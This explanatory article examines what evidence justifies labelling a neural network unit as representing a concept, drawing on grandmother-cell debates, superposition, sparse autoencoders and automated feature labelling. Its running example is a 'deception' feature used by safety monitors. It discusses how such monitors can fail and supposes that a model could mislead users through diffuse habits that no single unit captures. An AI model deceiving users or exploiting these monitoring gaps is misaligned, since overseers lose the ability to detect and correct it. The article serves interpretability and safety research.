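# What evidence justifies saying that a unit in a neural network represents a concept

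## Background: single brain cells, network units and their labels

A neural network, whether of brain cells or of software, is a large set of simple elements that pass signals to one another. Researchers often report that a single element represents a concept. For example, they may report that a cell in a monkey's brain represents faces, or that a number inside a language model represents deception. A unit is any single quantity that researchers can read from the network, and its label is a phrase in ordinary language for what the unit is supposed to represent. Neuroscientists have argued over such claims since the 1960s. The argument revived with artificial networks, because researchers can inspect every unit in them and language models can now write labels for millions of units.

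The labels have practical consequences. AI developers now cite readings of a model's internals when they report what it "was thinking" during a test, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals. A monitor that watches a unit labelled "deception" can be trusted only as far as the evidence supports that label.

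### From gnostic units to grandmother cells

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski gave the first detailed version of the idea in a 1967 book. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) describes how he built on work by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more specific shapes, and do so across a wider range of positions on the retina. Konorski reasoned that if this progression continued, it would end in single cells that respond to whole things, such as a face, a hand, an emotional expression or a place. He called these cells gnostic units and expected them to be grouped in fields, so that damage to one field would destroy one kind of recognition. This fitted clinical cases he knew of, in which patients with brain damage could no longer recognise faces.

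The name that stuck, "grandmother cell", comes from a joke that Jerry Lettvin of MIT told his students around 1969. In it, a fictional neurosurgeon finds about 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether she appears alive or stuffed, from the front or from behind, in a photograph or in a caricature. He removes all of them from the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy still remembers the red dress that walked around the house and the blintzes on Thursdays, but he cannot say who wore the dress or cooked the blintzes. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The story sets a demanding standard of evidence: the cells respond to nothing else, they respond however the mother appears, and removing them removes the concept and little else. The story involves thousands of cells, and neither Konorski nor Lettvin proposed the caricature in which exactly one cell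 stands for one's grandmother.

Gross's group, also at MIT, soon reported cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, that fired selectively to hands and to faces. Konorski took these cells as confirmation of his theory. Gross is more careful, because most face cells also fire, though more weakly, to many different faces, and they often vary in their response to different aspects of a face. A particular grandmother might then correspond to a specialised group of near-grandmother cells.

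The best-known statement of the single-cell view is Barlow's 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation*, which sets out five "dogmas" about the senses. One holds that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level cells, each of which matches a pattern of events about as complex as what a word stands for. Another holds that rapid firing in such a cell means high certainty that its pattern is present. Anyone who labels a network unit with a short phrase and reads its activation as a degree of confidence makes both assumptions, usually without saying so. Barlow thought each percept involved a small number of cells, which he called "cardinal" cells because cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous. His proposal lay between William James's 1890 idea of a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness attaches and Charles Sherrington's 1940 reply that the cells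 form a "million-fold democracy".

### Local and distributed codes

Work on artificial networks developed a modern version of Sherrington's democracy of cells. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a representation local when one element stands for one thing. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements stands for each thing, and each element helps represent many things. Ten on-off elements can stand for ten things under a local scheme, but they have 1,024 possible patterns.

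Much of Hinton and colleagues' case for distributed representations concerns generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, strengthening the connections from the chimpanzee pattern also changes the effects of the gorilla pattern, so the network will tend to respond as if gorillas like onions too. With a separate unit for each animal, this generalisation doesn't happen unless the designer adds a further mechanism. The one advantage they grant this local scheme is that the person who built the network can easily tell what each part stands for, which probably explains much of its appeal.

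Rolls (2016), in *Cortical coding*, describes a middle ground, the sparse distributed code, in which only a small proportion of the cells is active at any one time. Recordings from monkeys led Rolls to a graded version, in which a face cell fires strongly to a few faces and more and more weakly to a growing number of others. None of the cells came close to responding to only one picture in a set of 68. This is good evidence that the cells Rolls's group recorded were not grandmother cells. A single cell can still be meaningful, though, since it may respond only to faces.

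The debate over grandmother cells reopened when recordings from human patients showed single cells firing to several different pictures of one famous person. Since then, the debate has partly been about what the term means. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, treats the grandmother cell as a failed idea because nobody settled whether the cell should respond to sight alone or also to a voice and a smell, or whether it should respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother. Barwich explains the human cells by sparse coding, since they also fire to things that the patient associates with the person. Roy (2020), in a commentary on that paper, replies that these cells have every defining property of a grandmother cell. Roy also argues that a cell whose firing has a meaning of its own cannot belong to a population code, because in such a code, by definition, only the pattern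 across cells has meaning.

That definition looks too strict. In the distributed scheme of Hinton and colleagues, each active unit represents a "microfeature" of the item, so a unit can mean something by itself and still be part of a pattern. Finding a unit that responds to a concept doesn't show how many other units also respond to it, or what else the unit responds to.

### Neurons and directions

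The same dispute arose over networks that recognise images. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes a field in which some researchers report grandmother cells, others prefer to speak of object detectors, and others stress distributed codes. They disagree even though experimenters can examine every unit in these networks and test it with far more images than they could show a monkey.

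A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function $f$:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The output $a$ is the neuron's activation. A common choice for $f$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is zero unless the weighted sum passes a threshold. Training sets the weights, and nobody assigns the neuron a meaning. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, these neurons are in the feed-forward layers. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as firing when its activation is positive. The network computes new activations for every token, which is a word or piece of a word.

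All the activations at one point in the network form a vector $h$, which a researcher can also read along a direction. For a direction $v$ of length one, the reading is the dot product $v \cdot h$, which is large when $h$ is long and points the same way as $v$. Reading a single neuron is the case where $v$ lies along one of the axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features in general as directions. Its best-known example comes from word vectors, where taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" leads to "queen".

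Whether the axes deserve special attention depends on the layer. A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately somewhat encourages features to line up with the axes. The residual stream of a transformer, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to, has no such nonlinearity, so there is no reason to treat its single coordinates as natural units. One could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave identically.

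### Polysemantic units, superposition and learned features

Many neurons cannot be described by a single label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. Interpretability researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares this to what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that some neurons must then respond to several features, because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

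Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in small networks by training a model to represent five features in two dimensions and varying how often each feature was present. When the features were nearly always present, the model represented the two most important, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours. This interference is tolerable because two features seldom occur together, and a nonlinearity can filter some of it out. If one corner of the pentagon lies on the first axis, the first coordinate is positive for three of the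 five features, which makes it polysemantic.

A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

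If features do lie along directions that match no neuron, someone has to find those directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives the standard form:

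$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes each entry $z_i$, which is the activation of one learned feature. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction, which the decoder adds to the reconstruction in proportion to $z_i$. In the version *SAGE* (2025) describes, training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ plus a penalty on the size of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used autoencoders with up to 131,000 features per layer, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time.

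This training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and nothing in it refers to concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat the recovery of any particular structure as a separate question. Researchers in 2026 still disagree about whether learned features make better units than plain neurons.

### How a label gets written

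Researchers label units of all kinds in much the same way. They run the network on a large body of text or images, collect the inputs that activate the unit most, and look for what those inputs have in common. For a long time people did this by eye. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) instead used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on OpenAI's automatic measure, and OpenAI remarked that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

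Paulo and colleagues apply the method to learned features. They record every feature's activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it fires, mark the tokens it fires on and how strongly it fires on each, and ask a language model for a short description. One feature fired on phrases about returning, retreating and circling back, and the model described it as marking directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labeling a million features this way costs about $200.

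The choice of excerpts affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the excerpts that activated a feature most strongly, they often got specific descriptions that missed much of what the feature responds to. When they sampled evenly from weak to strong activations, the descriptions were sometimes too broad to be informative. In the largest autoencoder, 15% of features never fired in the sample, so there were no excerpts to label them from. Other features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. One had no simple description in terms of inputs, but activating it made the model produce words related to reputation.

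Researchers now label brain cells in a similar way. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) reports automatically written descriptions of single visual cells in monkeys, and concludes that words can capture the selectivity of most of them. It does not resolve the old debate over single cells versus populations.

In every case the procedure yields a hypothesis. Suppose all 40 excerpts for a unit come from scenes in which one character lies to another. "Deception" fits them all, but so do "dialogue in fiction", "secrets" and "conflict between two people", so the excerpts do not show which label is correct. They also include no cases of deception that did not activate the unit, since the method gathered only inputs that activated it. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly rate a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. For a moderate rating, they require the description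 to predict the unit's activation on new examples, some with the concept and some without it.

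## Stating exactly what is claimed

Nobody can test a label until they have settled what "represents" means. Suppose a language model's learned feature is labeled "deception" based on excerpts in which characters lie to one another. In the claim "this feature represents deception", "deception" could mean the word, the subject, a lie somebody tells in the text, or a lie the model itself is telling. A safety monitor needs to catch the model's own lies, but these excerpts contain only characters' lies. Below, a passage counts as deceptive if somebody in it deceives somebody else. People also use "represents" for at least five different claims.

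### Five claims in one sentence

| The claim | What it means for the "deception" feature | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to deception | Adding a lie to a passage raises the activation | The activation stays the same when somebody takes the lie out and leaves the rest alone |
| It responds to deception more than to other things | Deceptive passages activate it more than any other kind | Another kind of passage, say one about secrets, activates it just as much |
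| It responds to nothing else | The activation is zero wherever nobody deceives anybody | One honest passage that reliably activates it |
| It responds to deception in every form | White lies, forged accounts and misleading silences all activate it alike, in any language | One form of deception that leaves it silent |
| The network uses it as a sign of deception | Later layers handle a passage as deceptive because the feature is active | Changing its value makes no difference to how the model handles deception |

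The excerpts a typical label is based on give only weak support for the claim in the first row, but readers tend to take the label to mean the claim in the last row.

"Nothing else" and "every form" are universal claims, so one good counterexample refutes them, while no number of successes proves them. Brain cells are noisy, so a counterexample from a cell has to recur when the experimenter repeats the trial. A network usually gives the same activation every time, so rewording the passage is a better check than repeating it. Hardly any unit would meet the strict claim, so a useful claim gives rates. Precision is the share of a unit's firings in which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's appearances on which the unit fires. If one passage in ten is deceptive and a unit for deception has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3, a passage has a 90% chance of being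 deceptive when the unit fires, but the chance drops only from 10% to about 7% when it doesn't.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence about brain cells in a similar way. Their four dimensions are sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality, and functionality means that the rest of the brain uses the response. They define the other three with information theory. Let $s$ be the property of interest, $r$ the response and $n$ any other property of the input. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Then

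$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)},\qquad \text{invariance}=1-\frac{I(n;r\mid s)}{H(r\mid s)}$$

Pohl and colleagues warn that sensitivity and specificity mean something else in medical testing. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 passages are deceptive, and a feature fires on all 100 and also on 100 honest ones. As a medical test, it would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 89%. In information terms, the uncertainty about whether a passage is deceptive starts at 0.47 bits. The feature fires on a fifth of the passages, half of them deceptive, and all the other passages are honest. An average of 0.20 bits of uncertainty therefore remains, and the mutual information is 0.27 bits. That gives a sensitivity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.37.

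Mutual information also does not distinguish positive from negative association. A feature that fired on exactly the 900 honest passages would score a perfect 1 on both measures, even though it responded only to honesty. A high score therefore does not by itself establish even the claim in the first row.

All these measures depend on which other properties the experimenter thought to vary. Pohl and colleagues imagine a study of how the brain represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety whose ripe apples are red and whose unripe ones are green. Activity that tracks only colour will then seem to track ripeness. Adding a variety that can stay green when ripe lets the experimenter hold colour fixed and check whether the activity still carries information about ripeness. For the "deception" feature, the confounding property might be secrecy, so the experimenter would need examples of secrets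 that nobody lies about and of lies told in the open.

In real research too, the evidence can support one claim while another remains in dispute. Cells in the parietal cortex respond to the number of items in view, and when experimenters inactivated such cells in monkeys with a drug, the animals stopped responding to number. This is good evidence of use. Invariance is still in dispute, because one brain-imaging study that Pohl and colleagues cite found that the number a region responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items. The region may represent some mixture of number and size.

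### Carrying information

Philosophers have mostly asked what a state must do to be a representation at all. *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022) draws three requirements from that literature: the state must correlate with what it represents, it must have a characteristic effect on behaviour, and that behaviour, and so the representation, must serve a goal or purpose.

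Correlations are easy to find and do not by themselves show representation. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) remark, in an earlier draft of *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, that brain activity is sure to correlate with many things it does not represent. Mathematically, processing can preserve or lose information about the input but cannot add any, so the text of a passage already carries at least as much information about deception in the passage as any layer of the model does. As Pohl and colleagues explain for vision, later stages can put the information in a form that is more specific and less entangled with other information.

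Researchers usually look for information by decoding, which means training a classifier (called a probe when the system is a language model) to predict a property from activations. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the name "decoder's dictum" for the inference that successful decoding is strong evidence of what the activity represents. They argue that the dictum is false, mainly because we seldom know what information a classifier is using. For example, classifiers can tell from brain scans of the primary visual cortex which way a striped pattern is tilted, even though the scans are too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that code for tilt. There are several competing explanations, some of which attribute the success to artefacts in the data. Classifiers also decode the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex, where fewer than half the cells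 are sensitive to motion, than from a later area where most cells encode its direction, so anyone relying on decoding scores would look for the representation of motion in the wrong area.

Decoding can also succeed when it assumes the wrong representational scheme. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features, which works because the two map systematically onto each other.

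Pohl and colleagues defend decoding as evidence of sensitivity, one of their four dimensions, because they consider decoding accuracy a good measure of it. They add that many researchers use only linear classifiers, on the assumption that a single downstream cell could read whatever a linear classifier can. This makes it more plausible that the system uses the decoded information, but doesn't show that it does. Ritchie and colleagues do not deny that decoding reveals information, so the disagreement is mostly about how much follows from it. Reading off one learned feature is a simple kind of decoding, so it also isn't enough to establish representation.

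### Being used downstream

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns the philosophers' requirements into tests for language models. Harding first notes that a single activation carries no information on its own, because learning a quantity that never varies reduces nobody's uncertainty. A reading of 4.2 on the "deception" feature is informative only if we can compare it with the pattern of readings on other inputs and have some way to decode that pattern.

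For Harding, a layer carries information about a property if a probe can predict the property on inputs that played no part in its training. To test for use, the experimenter changes the activation vector $h$ to a new vector $a(h)$ that meets two conditions. Every successful probe $g$ that could plausibly resemble the way later layers read the property must become less certain:

$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))$$

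Probes for all other properties must give roughly the same predictions after the intervention as before. If the model's output then gets worse in the way expected if the claim is true, the model was using the information.

An intervention supports the claim only if it changes the output in the way the claim predicts. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time, and a researcher removes what is supposed to be the information about singular and plural. A shift to 50% each would support the claim. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not, even if it made the output worse, because the model would still prefer the singular. Likewise, ablating the "deception" feature should make the model worse at working out who lied in a story, without affecting its grammar or its grasp of the rest of the plot. Harding accepts that nobody can hold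 every other property fixed, and treats the test as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees.

Redundancy complicates the refutation in the table's last row. In their 2021 draft, Baker and colleagues included a fourth requirement, that nothing else does the same job. They argued that if two groups of cells each suffice to drive a behaviour, neither can be *the* representation. The published version lists only three requirements. In a network, ablating one of two redundant features might change nothing even though the model uses both. A null result therefore refutes the claim that the model depends on this feature alone, but does not settle whether the feature is one of several signs of deception.

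### Having the function of indicating something

Many philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it could also misrepresent it, as a map or a belief can. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that carrying information is factive for the philosopher Fred Dretske, meaning that a state carries the information that somebody is lying only if somebody is lying. On this view information cannot be false, so something else must explain how a state can misrepresent.

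The usual answer is function. Baker and colleagues give the example of animals that flee from a dark shape looming towards them. The activity of the cells involved correlates with the shape, but danger explains the flight, and scientists generally say that the animal represents danger. This is a claim about what the cells are *supposed* to indicate. Backward-looking accounts base function on history. On these accounts, a heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping sound, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. Forward-looking accounts base function on what a part contributes to a goal that the whole system pursues flexibly.

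Suppose the "deception" feature fires on an honest passage about keeping a birthday present secret. The feature may have misrepresented the passage as deceptive, or it may represent secrecy and have made no mistake. Correlations can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the firing is the same in both cases. Anyone who defends the label by calling the firing an error needs independent evidence of what the feature is for, because otherwise no honest passage could count against the label.

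Harding says that networks look like an easier case than animals here, because training optimises an explicit objective, but adds that models go through several rounds of training with different objectives and also perform tasks that nobody trained them on. If a direction survived training because it helped predict what liars in stories say next, then on the backward-looking account its function is to track lies in text, and the claim that it indicates the model's own lies needs separate support. A learned feature is even further removed, because the autoencoder's training kept it for helping to rebuild activations, which was never an objective of the language model.

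Harding also proposes a test for misrepresentation. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The experimenter changes the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while holding other properties steady. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

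*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's use of misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. It also objects that tying representation to a particular task, as Harding does, suits practical work but not a general theory. For judging a label, Harding's version seems more useful. It gives "the feature made an error" a meaning that an experiment can check, and it discourages the assumption that a feature which represents deception when the model summarises novels also does so when the model writes code.

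Some neuroscientists doubt the whole vocabulary. Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, argues that talk of encoding and decoding is so common that people forget it is a metaphor, and that it brings in what Brette calls a "bureaucratic model of the brain". A code links activity to stimuli, whereas a brain runs on causes and effects among its cells. The same objection applies easily to neural networks, because later layers multiply activations by weights and add up the results without using a label such as "deception". Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) defend the concept of representation against the proposal to describe the brain simply as a dynamical system, arguing that the concept connects the information a brain processes to the world in which the brain has to act. Brette's objection counts heavily against labels that rest on correlation alone, but much less where an intervention has shown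 what the activity does.

### Three definitions of a one-concept cell

The long argument about grandmother cells involves the same ambiguity. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) quotes three definitions. Gross defines a grandmother cell as one that responds *only* to one complex and meaningful stimulus. Barlow describes a high-level cell that is selective for some variables and invariant to others, and that might help us have and distinguish complex perceptions. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist who defends localist coding, holds that a localist unit stands for a single familiar thing and has no direct role in representing other things.

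A single recording can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. Roy describes a cell in a patient's hippocampus that fired to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also fired, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. The cell fits Barlow's definition well, but the word "only" in Gross's definition excludes it. Under Bowers's definition, the weaker response doesn't disqualify the cell as long as it plays no part in representing Goldberg, which only an experiment on how the response is used could establish. So Bowers and critics disagree about whether such cells exist partly because they disagree about which recordings would count as evidence.

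Roy's article starts with a strict definition of a grandmother cell, which must respond to a concept across the senses, but then accepts cells that respond to whole categories, such as faces or houses, in any one sense. Most of the evidence for these cells comes from vision alone. The looser standard makes grandmother cells much easier to find, but they are no longer the cells the strict definition described.

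### A concept as a set of data points

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) formalize both learning a concept and interpreting a unit as comparing sets. A concept is a set of data points, so "deception" is the set $C$ of activation vectors that come from deceptive passages in a dataset $X$. A unit also defines a set, $N$, which contains the points on which its activation is above zero. They compare $C$ and $N$ in three ways.

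- *Detection*: $N$ covers all of $C$, apart perhaps from points of zero probability.
- *Separation*: $N$ covers all of $C$ and contains no other point of $X$.
- *Approximation*: $N$ matches $C$, up to a stated error, across the whole space of possible activations, including regions from which the dataset has no points.

Detection is very weak, because a feature that fires on everything detects every concept. Separation combines "every form" with "nothing else", but only for the examples in the dataset. The feature from the 1,000 passages above detects deception perfectly but has a separation error of 10%, because it wrongly includes 100 passages. Approximation is closer to what people usually mean by a label, which they expect to hold for passages outside the dataset too.

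The account also shows that some kinds of unit cannot represent certain concepts. In an autoencoder with ReLU activations, a feature fires when its score $w \cdot x + b$ is positive. The score at the midpoint between two points is the average of their scores, so a feature that fires on two deceptive points also fires on any honest passage midway between them. Requiring several features to fire together doesn't help, because each feature that fires on both deceptive points also fires at the midpoint. Zhang and colleagues prove that one such feature can separate a concept only if a flat boundary can divide it from everything else. Combinations of features can separate some concepts that a single feature can't, such as one surrounded by other points, but they fail whenever a non-member lies inside the smallest convex region that contains the concept. These theorems describe what well-chosen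 weights could achieve, and training may not find such weights. The convexity limit need not apply to autoencoders that keep only the few highest scores for each input.

Finding the best unit for a concept is a different task from finding the best description of a unit, and the two can give different answers. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three features cover the concept "tiger", and one of them also covers cars. A researcher searching for a tiger feature could pick that one and label it "tiger" without learning that it also covers cars. Likewise, showing that a feature is the best deception feature in the model does not show that "deception" is the best description of it.

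Defining a concept by its members does not distinguish deception from secrecy if every deceptive passage in the dataset is about secrets and every passage about secrets is deceptive. The definition also leaves out how strongly a unit fires and whether the network uses the firing.

### The strong feature hypothesis

A claim about one unit is easy to confuse with a claim about the whole network. Considerable evidence supports the modest view that networks represent many concepts as directions. The *strong feature hypothesis* is that the whole computation consists of such directions and that each stands for something a person could name. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of labelled features would completely describe the model. One could then look for dangerous features and, finding none, conclude that the model is safe. Elhage and colleagues discuss this strategy.

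Units may not neatly match human concepts. A computation may need quantities that correspond to nothing in its input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and nobody could work out the counter's purpose from the texts on which its value is high. Everyday concepts also don't divide the world in one natural way. It isn't obvious whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds. A model that handles three colours and three shapes might have six features, while a large autoencoder trained on it finds nine, one for each coloured shape. Zhang and colleagues cite work arguing that machines have concepts that human languages have no words for. In their terms, the set of inputs that activates a unit is already a concept, so a unit is polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary.

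A system can also behave in a way that nothing inside it represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit. A chess program that searches thousands of positions may prefer a move because of the search as a whole, without any single quantity that represents the reason. A model might likewise mislead its users through many small habits, none of which involves a unit for deception. A particular feature could still represent deception in any of the five senses. But even if it passed every test in the table, it would be evidence only about the deception it responds to, and its inactivity would not show that the model was honest.

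## Choosing the inputs and measuring selectivity

Researchers testing a label have to choose which inputs to use, because they can't try them all. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, calculate that even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has about $10^{3010}$ possible versions. The choice matters because a unit can seem to represent one concept on one set of inputs and something quite different on another. Researchers usually take the examples that activate the unit most, sample ordinary text or images, write examples by hand, or use an algorithm to construct inputs that activate the unit.

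### Top-activating examples

Most labels start from the examples with the highest activations, which can be misleading even though they often look convincing. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran the language model BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer outputs at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence. They call each of these numbers a neuron.

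The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed across three collections of text. In the Quora data, they were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, they described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters pulling out objects, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections could have confidently labeled the neuron, but the label would have failed on the other two.

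To see how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. They did not know whether a set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

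Random directions, which nobody expects to stand for concepts, produced patterns as readily as neurons did. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences furthest out in any direction often resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the group furthest out differs between collections. A common theme among a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence about the unit unless the top examples for random directions have less in common.

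Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked beyond the top examples and checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rises. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 7.4% showed one in both the novels and the question-answering passages. If the trends in the two collections were unrelated, about 6% of pairs would show one in both by chance (27.0% times 22.7%). A few trends may hold for English in general, but most are specific to one collection.

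These neurons are coordinates of a layer's output, and as with coordinates of the residual stream, there is little reason to treat them as natural units. Their failure to do better than random directions is therefore not very surprising, and it is weaker evidence about feed-forward neurons or learned features. The same precautions still apply to any unit and take little effort. A researcher can look at top examples from several collections and run the same procedure on random directions.

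### Ordinary text and hand-written templates

Sampling text at random avoids selecting inputs by how strongly they activate the unit. It also includes passages on which the unit is inactive, which are needed to measure recall. But most concepts are rare. If one passage in 10,000 contains a lie, a sample of 100,000 passages will include about ten with lies, and those may all come from a single genre, such as crime novels.

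A sample also lacks whatever the corpus lacks. In November 2026 the pseudonymous author testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised this point about recent work by Goodfire, an interpretability company that had reported that the neurons of transformers are easier to interpret than researchers assumed. The post asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests adding several unusual kinds:

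- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- gibberish
- "glitch" tokens that set off strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards

The post reports no experiments, so Goodfire's result may well hold on such texts. But a monitor for deception would have to work on jailbreaks and system prompts, and a sample of web pages may contain hardly any of either.

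Hand-written templates solve the problem of rarity. A researcher might write a story in which Anna breaks a vase and tells her mother that the cat did it, and a second version in which the cat really did it. The two stories differ in one fact, so if the "deception" feature fires only on the first, there are few possible explanations. But the result may depend on the story. A feature that responds to children in trouble would also fire only on the first version, because Anna isn't in trouble in the second.

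*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) describes templates as too rigid and corpus samples as too loose. A template fixes everything about the prompt, so the result depends on undeclared choices. Nobody can describe the population that a result from a corpus sample applies to, because sampling fixes nothing about the prompt.

### Inputs built to excite the unit

A researcher can also build inputs instead of searching for them. Ponce and colleagues did this for cells in the inferior temporal cortex of six monkeys, using a generative network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They began with 40 random textures, showed each one to the monkey for a tenth of a second and counted the cell's spikes. An algorithm then kept the ten pictures that produced the most spikes and made 30 new ones by mutating and recombining the earlier lists. After up to 250 generations, over one to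 three hours, they had pictures selected by the cell's responses.

Firing to the evolved pictures changed significantly over the session in 45 of 46 experiments. The best evolved picture and the best natural one differed significantly in effect in 25 experiments, and the evolved picture was stronger in 24 of those. Evolved pictures can also cast doubt on a label. Ponce and colleagues tested one cell on 2,550 natural images, and five of the ten that made it fire most showed the head and torso of a monkey, so "monkey" would be the obvious label. In three separate experiments, the pictures evolved for this cell showed a brown shape on a plain background, topped by a small round pink or brown patch with dark spots. That could be a crude monkey, or it could be a combination of colours and shapes that monkeys happen to have. In the second case, monkeys would often make the cell fire, but the cell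 would be detecting the combination and not monkeys as such.

*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that when researchers show visual cells a broad range of images, most cells respond strongly to pictures with little or no connection in meaning. Its example is a cell that might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. If researchers tested that cell with a narrower set of images, any one of these could look like the right label.

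Synthesised inputs can also mislead, because they may resemble nothing that the animal or network ever meets. Ponce and colleagues suggest that some of theirs lie beyond the normal range of the animals' experience. The input that excites a unit most may also not be typical of the inputs that usually make it fire. The kind of picture affected another measured property of the cells too, since their order of preference among pictures was more stable across changes of position, size and rotation for natural pictures than for evolved ones.

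People often can't tell what the generated images show, either. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale and colleagues generated images for units of AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and asked volunteers whether each set of images had an object in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the output units, each of which is trained to respond to one category. In the two hidden layers tested, only 4% and 3% of units reached that level of agreement, and the object people named for those units usually did not match the photograph that activated the unit most.

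The approach is harder to apply to text because a program cannot change a word slightly, as it can a pixel. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) reports only two earlier attempts to apply it to language.

### Testing face cells on other things

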